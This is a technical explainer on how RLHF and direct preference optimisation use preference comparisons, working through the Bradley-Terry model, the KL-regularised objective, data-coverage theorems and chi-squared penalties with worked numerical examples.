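# RLHF and direct preference optimisation: what each can reach beyond the preference data

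## How the two methods use the same comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both train a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, then usually fine-tune it on example answers that people have written, and only then bring in preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the main reason for the preference stage in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially when the aim is something like tone or politeness and no single answer is correct.

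RLHF is the older method and has two stages. The developer first fits a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons, and then trains the language model on answers that it generates itself, using the reward model's scores as the signal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to replace both stages by fitting the language model directly to the comparisons. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of RLHF when that paper came out in May 2023. The simpler method made it possible for them to work in the field.

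It is less clear whether the simplification also has drawbacks. DPO trains only on answers already in the dataset, while RLHF generates new ones throughout training. This difference may let RLHF go beyond what the comparisons cover in a way that DPO cannot, but that depends on what each method computes.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Preference data consist of prompts with two answers each and a label for the preferred one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The label records only that the person preferred GPT-4's answer.

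Labels of this kind are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts, the researchers themselves agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment questions and 46% of the summaries. So the usual approach treats a label as the outcome of a chance event whose odds depend on the quality of the two answers. The standard version is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

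P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula above by assuming that a person perceives each answer's reward plus some random error and picks the answer with the larger total. This gives exactly that formula if the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

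The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, and a different number for the next prompt, would not change the probability that one answer is preferred to another. Preference data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, and the DPO derivation relies on this fact. The model also excludes circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

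To build an explicit reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l,

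−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Training the reward model is ordinary classification. Liu and colleagues point out that if only the last layer changes, it reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The trained model can score any answer to any prompt, including those that no one has compared, but training does nothing to check those scores.

### The objective and its best solution

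In the second stage of RLHF the language model becomes a policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a probability distribution π(y | x) over the answers to a prompt. The model from which preference training starts is the reference model, π_ref. Training aims to maximise

average reward of the policy's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour answers to which the reference model gives low probability. The positive number β sets the weight of this penalty. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out that, because the average is over the policy's own answers, measuring the divergence or reducing it directly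 requires samples from the current policy.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the answers and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define a good answer, because the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

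The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines are enough to find it. For one prompt, the policy should maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one, log(π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)]). The expression in square brackets is the reference probability, reweighted by reward. Summed over all answers it does not come to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one:

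π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), so only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_opt.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Halving β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. An answer with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference (2022)* interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated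 reward as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the policy wrote only 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^113 answers. RLHF avoids the sum by approaching the optimum through trial and error, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

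### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Every reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy reveals the reward, apart from the term with Z(x). But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and in the subtraction it cancels:

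P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))).

The intractable sum has gone, and so has the reward. What remains is a prediction about human choices in terms of two language models, one of them fixed. DPO puts the trainable policy π in the place of π_opt and adjusts it, exactly as one would adjust a reward model, to make the observed labels probable. The loss for one pair is

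−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. In the example with three answers and β = 1, the optimal policy has implicit rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus β log Z(x), which is 0.77 here. Subtracting the same amount from each reward keeps the differences between them, and the comparisons can determine only these differences.

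The gradient of the DPO loss (the direction in which training moves the parameters) raises the log-probability of the preferred answer, y_w, and lowers that of the rejected answer, y_l. It weights each pair by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), so pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order affect training much more than pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, raising the probability of one answer and lowering that of the other made the summaries degenerate into endless repetition of a single word.

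### One prompt, two training steps

DPO's training program never generates text. In a step on the question about the South African president, it retrieves both stored answers and computes the log-probability of each under the policy and the reference model. To use made-up numbers with β = 0.1, the reference model might give −40 for GPT-4's longer answer and −6 for "Jacob Zuma", while the policy, partway through training, might give −38 and −9. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. Their gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance that a person prefers GPT-4's answer, the loss is 0.47, and the weight on the update is 0.38. On the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every gap is zero and every weight is 0.5.

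In an RLHF step, the program takes only the prompt from a stored comparison. The two stored answers were used earlier to help fit the reward model. The policy generates a new answer, perhaps "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa", which is not in the preference data, and the reward model scores it at 1.4. If the policy's log-probability for this answer is −12 and the reference model's is −15, the drift penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the net reward is 1.1. PPO compares this with the expected reward for the prompt, say 0.8, and makes the answer somewhat more probable because the net reward is higher. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes the usual implementation, in which the program adds the reward model's score at the last token and subtracts the penalty token by token.

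This is the difference between offline and online training. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while online training samples answers from the policy as it changes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, show that this choice is independent of the loss by running the same DPO-like loss both ways and changing only where the answers come from. DPO can also run online if a reward model, an AI judge or a person labels fresh pairs. RLHF therefore differs from ordinary DPO in two respects, the separate reward model and the fresh answers, and an experiment that compares only the two complete methods cannot separate the effects of the two.

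Older work uses "online" and "offline" differently. Ziegler and colleagues called a run "online" when people kept labelling new answers from the changing policy and the researchers periodically refitted the reward model. Their "offline" runs still used PPO on fresh answers, so researchers today would class those as online too.

### Four meanings of "beyond the preference data"

The claim that a method goes beyond its preference data can mean at least four things.

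The preference data may include a prompt but not a particular answer to it, such as the short sentence about Ramaphosa. RLHF scores such answers at every step. When DPO changes the probabilities of two stored answers, it also shifts those of many others, because all answers share the same network and their probabilities must sum to 1. However, its loss has no term to determine which of these other answers should become more likely.

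A prompt may be missing from the preference data altogether. Developers have many more prompts than labels. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, give the example of a public collection of a million prompts from real users with no preference labels. RLHF can train on these prompts because the policy generates answers and the reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO can use them only after someone produces and labels a pair of answers for each. After training, people will type new prompts, which a policy trained by either method may handle well or badly.

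A harder standard is to give better answers than any in the data. A label ranks two answers but doesn't show whether either is good. The person could have preferred one of the answers about the president even if both had been wrong. To do better than such data, a model has to learn a tendency from the comparisons and extend it beyond them. If correct answers beat wrong ones in some pairs and brief answers beat rambling ones in others, a reward model may give its highest score to an answer that is both correct and brief, even if the dataset contains none. A DPO policy may learn the same tendency. Most answers absent from a dataset are worse than those in it, so a method that can produce new answers won't necessarily produce better ones.

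Finally, RLHF may not reach its optimal policy in practice when an excellent answer is one that the reference model almost never gives. Suppose the reference model gives such an answer once in a billion attempts, and all its other answers have equal rewards. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 2.1 is enough for the optimal policy to give the excellent answer half the time. That advantage is not extraordinary, since it means people would prefer the answer in 89% of comparisons. But RLHF can reinforce the answer only after sampling it. If the policy kept sampling at the reference model's rate, two million samples, the length of a training run by Ziegler and colleagues, would have about one chance in 500 of including it. If the answer is in the dataset, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it, DPO trains on it directly, however unlikely the reference model is to give it.

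### No new human judgement

The reward model in RLHF is trained on the same labels that DPO uses, and is normally frozen while the policy trains. It scores new answers that no person has looked at, based on what it learned from those labels and from earlier training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, relate this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which a quantity computed from data cannot contain more information about the source than the data did. Training a reward model on the labels can only lose information about what people prefer, and sampling from the policy cannot create any. The paper adds that one could in principle calculate the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling. On this view, the extra steps in RLHF should gain nothing.

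Reinforcement learning has a long record of doing better with fresh experience than with a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues argue that this record comes from settings where each new attempt receives its true reward, such as the score in a game. In RLHF, the reward is an estimate based on the same pairs that the offline method already has.

The argument does not apply if people go on labelling while the policy trains. Ziegler and colleagues did this in their experiments with summaries of Reddit posts, and labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's answers. Continued labelling made almost no difference on the simpler style tasks. The argument also does not apply if a program can check the answers, or if the developer trains the reward model on a wider set of comparisons than DPO receives. Unlabelled prompts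 are a borderline case, since they add information about what users ask but not about which answers they like.

Where the labels are the same and the reward model stays fixed, any advantage of RLHF has to come from how it uses the labels. It may generalise from them better. A network that learns to score answers and a network that learns to produce them can start from the same checkpoint, fit the same pairs, and still differ in how they rank answers outside those pairs. Generating many answers may also make the policy reflect the learned reward more fully. Li and colleagues separate three sources of error: mistakes in the reward itself, training on too few answers, and training on too few prompts. The first affects every method, while RLHF can reduce the other two by using more computation, without any further labels.

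The other possible source of difference is how the methods control drift from the reference model. RLHF penalises drift on the answers the policy currently gives. DPO uses the reference model only to compute log-ratios for the two answers in each stored comparison, and its loss depends only on the gap between those log-ratios.

### The claim that the methods are equivalent

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a simpler method that "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". They supported this with a theorem about equivalent reward functions, meaning those that differ, for each prompt, only by an amount that is the same for all answers. Equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal policy, so they can be treated as one. The theorem states that each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is the implicit reward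 of some policy. Up to this equivalence, DPO can therefore represent every reward that an explicit reward model could, provided that the policy can take any form.

The claim depends on several assumptions. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to longer rankings. The reference model must give every possible answer a probability above zero, and β must be positive. The derived optimum is the best of all probability distributions, but a real network can express only some of them. The results are equal only if both methods reach their optimum, and RLHF does so only approximately, through sampling. Li and colleagues observe that merging the two stages into one loss requires the same training distribution for the reward and the policy, which RLHF does not have once the policy generates its own answers.

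Swamy and colleagues later proved a version that states the conditions for networks. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, optimisation is exact, and the network can express the best DPO policy, then RLHF and DPO have the same solutions, however few comparisons there are and whatever they cover. They doubt that these conditions hold in practice, partly because a reward may be easier to learn than a policy. Song and colleagues attribute the failure of the equivalence to the coverage of the data, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, attribute it to the quality of the reference model.

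Rafailov and colleagues listed among the open questions how a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward. Their first results, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, suggested that the two generalise similarly, but they asked for a more comprehensive study.

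## Proofs about data coverage

Preference data never determine the reward of every possible answer. Song and colleagues therefore asked how far each method can fall short of the best policy if its learned reward is accurate on answers like those in the data but may be wrong elsewhere. Under their theorems, RLHF can succeed with less data coverage than DPO. In the proofs, DPO can fail by favouring answers far outside its data, though people often cite the result as proof that it cannot go beyond the data.

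### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues assume that both answers in each comparison are samples from the reference model. Coverage then depends on the reference model's probabilities, not on which answers are in the dataset. The short sentence about Ramaphosa is well covered if the reference model would often write it, even if none of the comparisons in the dataset include it.

The basic quantity is the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). If it is 100, the policy gives an answer 100 times as often as the reference model does, and a mistake in that answer's reward counts 100 times as much for the policy as it did when the developer fitted the reward. Global coverage holds with constant C_global if

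π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_global for every policy, prompt and answer.

For any answer, "every policy" includes one that always gives it, so the reference model must give each answer a probability of at least 1/C_global. This requirement is very strong. The style task in Ziegler et al. allowed about 10^113 answers, so at least one must have a probability of about 10^−113 or less, which makes C_global at least about 10^113.

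Local coverage requires the same limit, with its own constant C_local, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is below a chosen value. Song and colleagues call this set of policies a KL ball. C_local cannot exceed C_global, because the ball contains only some of the policies.

### How a DPO policy can fit the data and still fail

Suppose DPO training has gone well, so that the implicit reward, with the constant β log Z(x) added back, matches the true reward with an average squared error of only ε over the reference model's answers. Song and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.1) that, without global coverage, some policy meets this standard but has an RLHF objective of minus infinity under the true reward.

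The proof uses one prompt and three answers, and the reference model gives probability only to the first two. The best policy divides all its probability between those two. Lowering both of their implicit rewards by a small amount √ε multiplies each probability by exp(−√ε/β). Because probabilities must sum to 1, the remainder goes to the third answer. With √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third answer receives 9.5%. The reference model gives it zero, so the KL divergence is infinite.

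More comparisons of the first two answers would not correct their implicit rewards. Both are too low by the same amount, so the difference between them is already correct, and the DPO loss depends only on that difference.

The result is weaker than "minus infinity" suggests, because the infinity comes entirely from the drift penalty and the value would be the same if the third answer were excellent. The proposition also shows only that such a policy fits the data, not that training would find it.

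With global coverage, DPO does have a guarantee. Theorem 4.1 limits its shortfall from the best policy to a constant times C_global × √ε. The proof has two main steps:

1. A DPO policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so any shortfall must come from errors in that reward. The shortfall is at most the average error (true reward minus implicit reward) on the best policy's answers, minus the average error on the DPO policy's answers.
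2. Neither policy gives any answer more than C_global times as often as the reference model. For pairs with one answer from each policy, the average squared error is therefore at most C_global² times its value on pairs from the reference model. Taking the square root gives C_global × √ε.

### What a bounded reward gives RLHF

Song and colleagues assume that the explicit reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′. Their Lemma 4.1 then limits the optimal RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference model to 2R′/β. RLHF maximises average reward minus a penalty of β times this divergence. The reference model has a penalty of zero, and the optimal policy must do at least as well on this objective, so its penalty cannot exceed its gain in average reward, which is at most 2R′. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural).

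Theorem 4.2 repeats the argument of Theorem 4.1 using this limit. The RLHF policy is certain to lie in a KL ball of known size, so local coverage is enough. The shortfall is at most a constant times C_local × √ε, where ε is now the explicit reward model's average squared error. The bad DPO policy in Proposition 4.1 lies outside every such ball.

When the reference model gives some answer zero probability, C_global is infinite while C_local stays finite, and only RLHF has a guarantee.

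The theorems give a necessary condition for DPO but only a sufficient one for RLHF. Song and colleagues leave open whether RLHF needs local coverage. They conjecture that data covering only the best policy would not be enough.

### An example with three answers

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used an example with three answers to compare the policies each method allows. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every optimal RLHF policy for a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimise the DPO loss without being optimal for RLHF. The first half follows from the formula DPO is built on, since putting an optimal RLHF policy into the DPO loss gives back the loss of its reward model. If RLHF can reach a policy by exploiting a mistake in the reward model, DPO can therefore reach it too.

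For the second half, the data consist of a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Optimal RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), because the equal reference probabilities cancel. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive, whether a is 1 or 0.1 and wherever the rest of the probability goes. RLHF cannot produce the policy in the middle row, because its optimum gives the third answer zero probability, as the reference model does.

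Song and colleagues object that this example works only if people prefer the first answer every time, which would imply an infinite gap in reward. Their own proposition does not rely on that assumption.

Real language models give no answer a probability of exactly zero. Let the reference model give the third answer with a probability of one in a million, and take the other two as 0.5 each. The KL divergence of the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) is then

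0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.000001) = −0.16 + 12.34 ≈ 12.2 nats.

The DPO loss is zero both for this policy and for one that always gives the first answer. At β = 0.1, however, this policy's penalty is 1.2, compared with 0.07 for the other. RLHF would produce this policy only if the reward model scored the third answer about 1.5 higher than the first.

The small probability also removes the strict separation between the methods. A single comparison between the first two answers places no limit on the third answer's reward, so a reward model could fit the data perfectly and still score the third answer 1.5 higher. RLHF and DPO then allow essentially the same policies but arrive at one in different ways. The policy RLHF reaches depends on how the reward model scores an answer unlike those it was trained on, while the policy DPO reaches depends on where probability moves as a side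 effect of updates to the stored answers.

### DPO is not confined to covered answers

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* by Raheja and Pochhi (2026) gives the usual explanation of these theorems, which is that offline methods "cannot explore", so good answers outside the data receive no training signal. DPO does lack a direct signal for such answers, but in both counterexamples it fails by giving uncovered answers too much probability, which its loss does not prevent. RLHF is the method whose optimum is confined to the answers that the reference model can give.

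Theorem 4.2 doesn't involve exploration either, since it takes a fixed reward model and assumes that RLHF finds its exact optimum. RLHF's advantage in the theorem comes from the limit on drift. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO would have the same guarantee if it were restricted to policies in the same KL ball. Their HyPO algorithm approximates this restriction by penalising drift on fresh, unlabelled answers.

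Song and colleagues prove that DPO can raise the probability of the best answer even when that answer is missing from the data and the probability of every answer in the data falls. This requires a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features of the answers, and data that vary along all of those features.

For example, suppose three answers have clarity levels of 0, 1 and 2, the true reward equals the level, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The data compare only the first two. Under the linear rule, the gap between those two also determines the gap between the second and the third. With β = 1, DPO gives the three answers probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The third answer, which was never compared, is now the most likely, and the other two are less likely than before.

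RLHF would reach the same policy with an explicit reward model that is linear in the same feature. If people liked level 1 best and found level 2 condescending, both methods would make the same mistake.

### How much the KL penalty protects

RLHF's guarantee depends on the reward being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the reward model's score for an uncovered answer could grow without limit. They consider unbounded scores unrealistic because developers normally clip or rescale them, whereas DPO's log-ratios have no natural limit.

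But a bounded reward can still be badly wrong. Suppose the reward model scores the first two answers at −1 and the third, one-in-a-million answer at 1, while the true reward of all three is −1. With β = 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy gives the third answer 99.8% of the time. Its KL divergence is 13.8 nats, well within the limit of 20. Yet the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers is only four in a million.

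Theorem 4.2 still holds in this case, but its bound is too loose to guarantee anything. A policy that always gives the third answer lies within the 20-nat ball, so C_local is a million, the same as C_global. Ignoring the theorem's constant, the bound is a million times √ε, or 2,000, while any two scores here differ by at most 2.

Even a much smaller KL divergence allows very large ratios. A policy that gives the one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time has raised its probability 10,000-fold, yet its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. The divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the policy gives this answer too rarely for it to affect the average much. Song and colleagues make the general point that, with the KL divergence held fixed, the ratio can grow exponentially as the policy gives the answer less often.

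In practice, RLHF might never sample the third answer during training. Rare answers are hard for it to find, whether they are excellent or overrated, and the theorems leave this out because they assume exact optimisation. They give a reason to expect RLHF to cope better with poor coverage, but not an estimate of how much better. Tang and colleagues dispute, based on an experiment, that coverage explains the gaps seen in training at all.

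### A penalty based on the ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that the KL penalty is too weak for either RLHF or DPO. They attribute over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, largely to existing algorithms using the information in the data badly, rather than to the data containing too little information to avoid it. They cite a 2023 result that, for policies linear in known features, the guarantees of both PPO and DPO depend on the policy the data cover least, even if the data cover a good policy well.

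Their remedy is the chi-squared divergence. Apart from a constant shift and scale, it is the average of the ratio π / π_ref over the policy's own answers. This average is 1 for the reference model and about 101 for the policy that gives the one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time, so the chi-squared penalty rises sharply where the KL penalty hardly changes.

This average measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error on a policy's answers is at most √C × √ε, where C is that policy's average ratio. In the example where RLHF gives the bad answer 99.8% of the time, √C is about 998 and √ε is 0.002, so the bound is 2.0, almost exactly the average error on that policy's answers.

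Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) adds this penalty to DPO with a small change to the loss. Write z for the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). DPO uses β log z as an answer's implicit reward, and χPO uses β(z + log z). The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty. χPO must keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some answers' probabilities to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. χPO also clips the gap between the two implicit rewards in each pair.

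If true rewards span a range R, the best policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to roughly 1 + R/β under this combined penalty, and up to about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, these factors are 21 and 485 million. In the example with the overrated third answer, the combined penalty would let its probability rise from one in a million to only about 18 in a million.

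χPO limits excellent rare answers just as strongly. An answer that starts with a one-in-a-billion probability and could rise to one half under the KL penalty would reach only about 19 in a billion under χPO. χPO is safer than DPO because it stays closer to what the data support, so it does not help a model reach further beyond the data.

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues compares χPO's policy with any other policy. With a suitable β, its shortfall from the other policy is proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's average ratio and n is the number of comparisons. The data therefore need to cover only that policy well. A popular alternative, which adds a term to DPO that rewards imitating the reference model's answers, has no such guarantee for realistic networks.

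The theorem has conditions of its own:

- The χPO loss still looks only at stored answers. To control the others, Huang and colleagues assume that the implicit rewards of any two answers differ by no more than a fixed amount, for every policy the network can express. This excludes policies like (0.1, 0, 0.9) by assumption. They prove a similar guarantee for RLHF with an explicit reward model and a chi-squared penalty, and there they do not need this assumption.
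- The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, which the developer does not know. A default choice that needs no such knowledge gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to C/√n.
- Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. For more general preferences, such as circular ones, Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single policy cannot be enough.

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to data in which some labels are corrupted or have to stay private. It replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared error on the predicted probability.

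### When the reference model favours the rejected answer

Yang and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred answer in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. From the formula for the optimal policy,

log(π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x)) = log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β.

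The condition fails when the rejected answer is so much more probable under the reference model that the reward term cannot offset the difference. In the example about the South African president, the reference model's log-probability for GPT-4's answer was 34 lower than for "Jacob Zuma". If people would choose GPT-4's answer 95% of the time, the reward gap would be about 3. Dividing that by β = 0.1 gives 30, which still leaves GPT-4's answer 4 lower in log-probability. The optimal RLHF policy would therefore be about 55 times as likely to write "Jacob Zuma" as to write GPT-4's exact answer.

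Yang and colleagues then describe how DPO can get stuck. Partway through training in that example, the policy had improved on the reference model and lowered the loss but still strongly favoured the wrong answer. They call this region the "undesirable solution space". The weight on each update also shrinks during training and would fall to 0.03 by the time the two answers were equally likely.

Their main theorem states that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if the condition holds for every pair. The "only if" half is less convincing than the "if" half. Its proof uses a pair in which the same response is always preferred, and shows that DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap without limit, past the point where RLHF would stop. That is correct, but it is also true of pairs that satisfy the condition.

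In the "if" half, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so some of them favour the answer that people usually reject. If the data on the president question contained both outcomes in a 95 to 5 ratio, the DPO loss would be lowest at an implicit reward gap of about 3, the same gap as at the RLHF optimum. Both methods would then produce a policy that favours "Jacob Zuma". According to an appendix to the paper, the algebra behind DPO holds whichever answer the optimal policy favours. The condition therefore identifies pairs on which a poor reference model outweighs people's preferences in the objective that both methods share.

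Such pairs may be common. Yang and colleagues measured the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1 and found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated it. The exact figure is hard to interpret because the reward term averaged only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that small would mean people were almost indifferent between the answers, so the scores were probably not on that model's scale. Answer length also affects the figure, since a long answer usually has a much lower total probability than a short one, whatever its quality. Still, even a reward gap of 1 would add only 10, which is small compared with the standard deviation of the reference model's log-ratios, about 47.

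The researchers also deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own variant, which requires a wider gap in favour of the preferred answer, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This suggests that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference model. The experiment did not include RLHF, so it does not show whether an explicit reward model and newly generated answers would have done better from the same start.

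## Proofs about learning a reward before a policy

The coverage theorems show how DPO can go wrong on answers outside its data, but they assume a given accuracy for the learned reward. They don't explain why fitting an explicit reward model first should help, when that model learns from the same labels as DPO and sampling adds no new judgements. One proposed explanation is that a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it, so it can be learned more accurately from the same labels. Another is that a network with limited capacity may be able to express a good reward but not a good policy, or the reverse. Theory supports both explanations, but only under hard-to-check assumptions about people's preferences and about networks.

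### When the reward model makes no difference

Swamy and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO are equivalent if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. This is because both methods then find the same reward function, the one that makes the labels most probable. In RLHF, reinforcement learning then looks for the optimal policy for that function, which is the policy DPO already has.

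To test this on language models, they trained two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each summary with one written by a person. Every run used the DPO loss, so differences in the results could not come from the loss. For the online runs, they fitted an explicit reward model to the same human comparisons. It started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, with one linear layer added. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO.

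| Win rate against human summaries (%) | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before preference training | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Starting from the fine-tuned model, online DPO finished about 6 points ahead of one pass of offline DPO with the same number of gradient steps. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the DPO policy improved further, by almost 10 points in the smaller model, with a reward model trained on the comparisons that DPO had already used. At least one condition of the theorem must therefore fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues argue that optimisation, which is never exact, was equally inexact in both kinds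 of run, so they looked for the cause elsewhere.

### Judging may be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues base their explanation on the generation-verification gap, which means that for many problems it is easier to check a solution than to find one. In their example of a maze, learning to judge routes requires only some examples in which a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall beats any other, whereas learning to walk the maze from preferences requires examples that establish the best direction at every junction.

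A similar problem arises for a language model because it writes one token at a time, so the probability of each token has to reflect the rewards of all the ways the answer might continue. In reinforcement learning, the Q-function gives each token a value based on these continuations. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin an answer with token A or token B. After B, every continuation earns a reward of 1. After A, half of the continuations earn 0 and half earn 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy begins with A 61% of the time, although the average reward is the same after both tokens, because it can favour the better continuations later. An explicit reward model has to learn only the scores of finished answers, while a DPO policy also has to learn the value of every opening.

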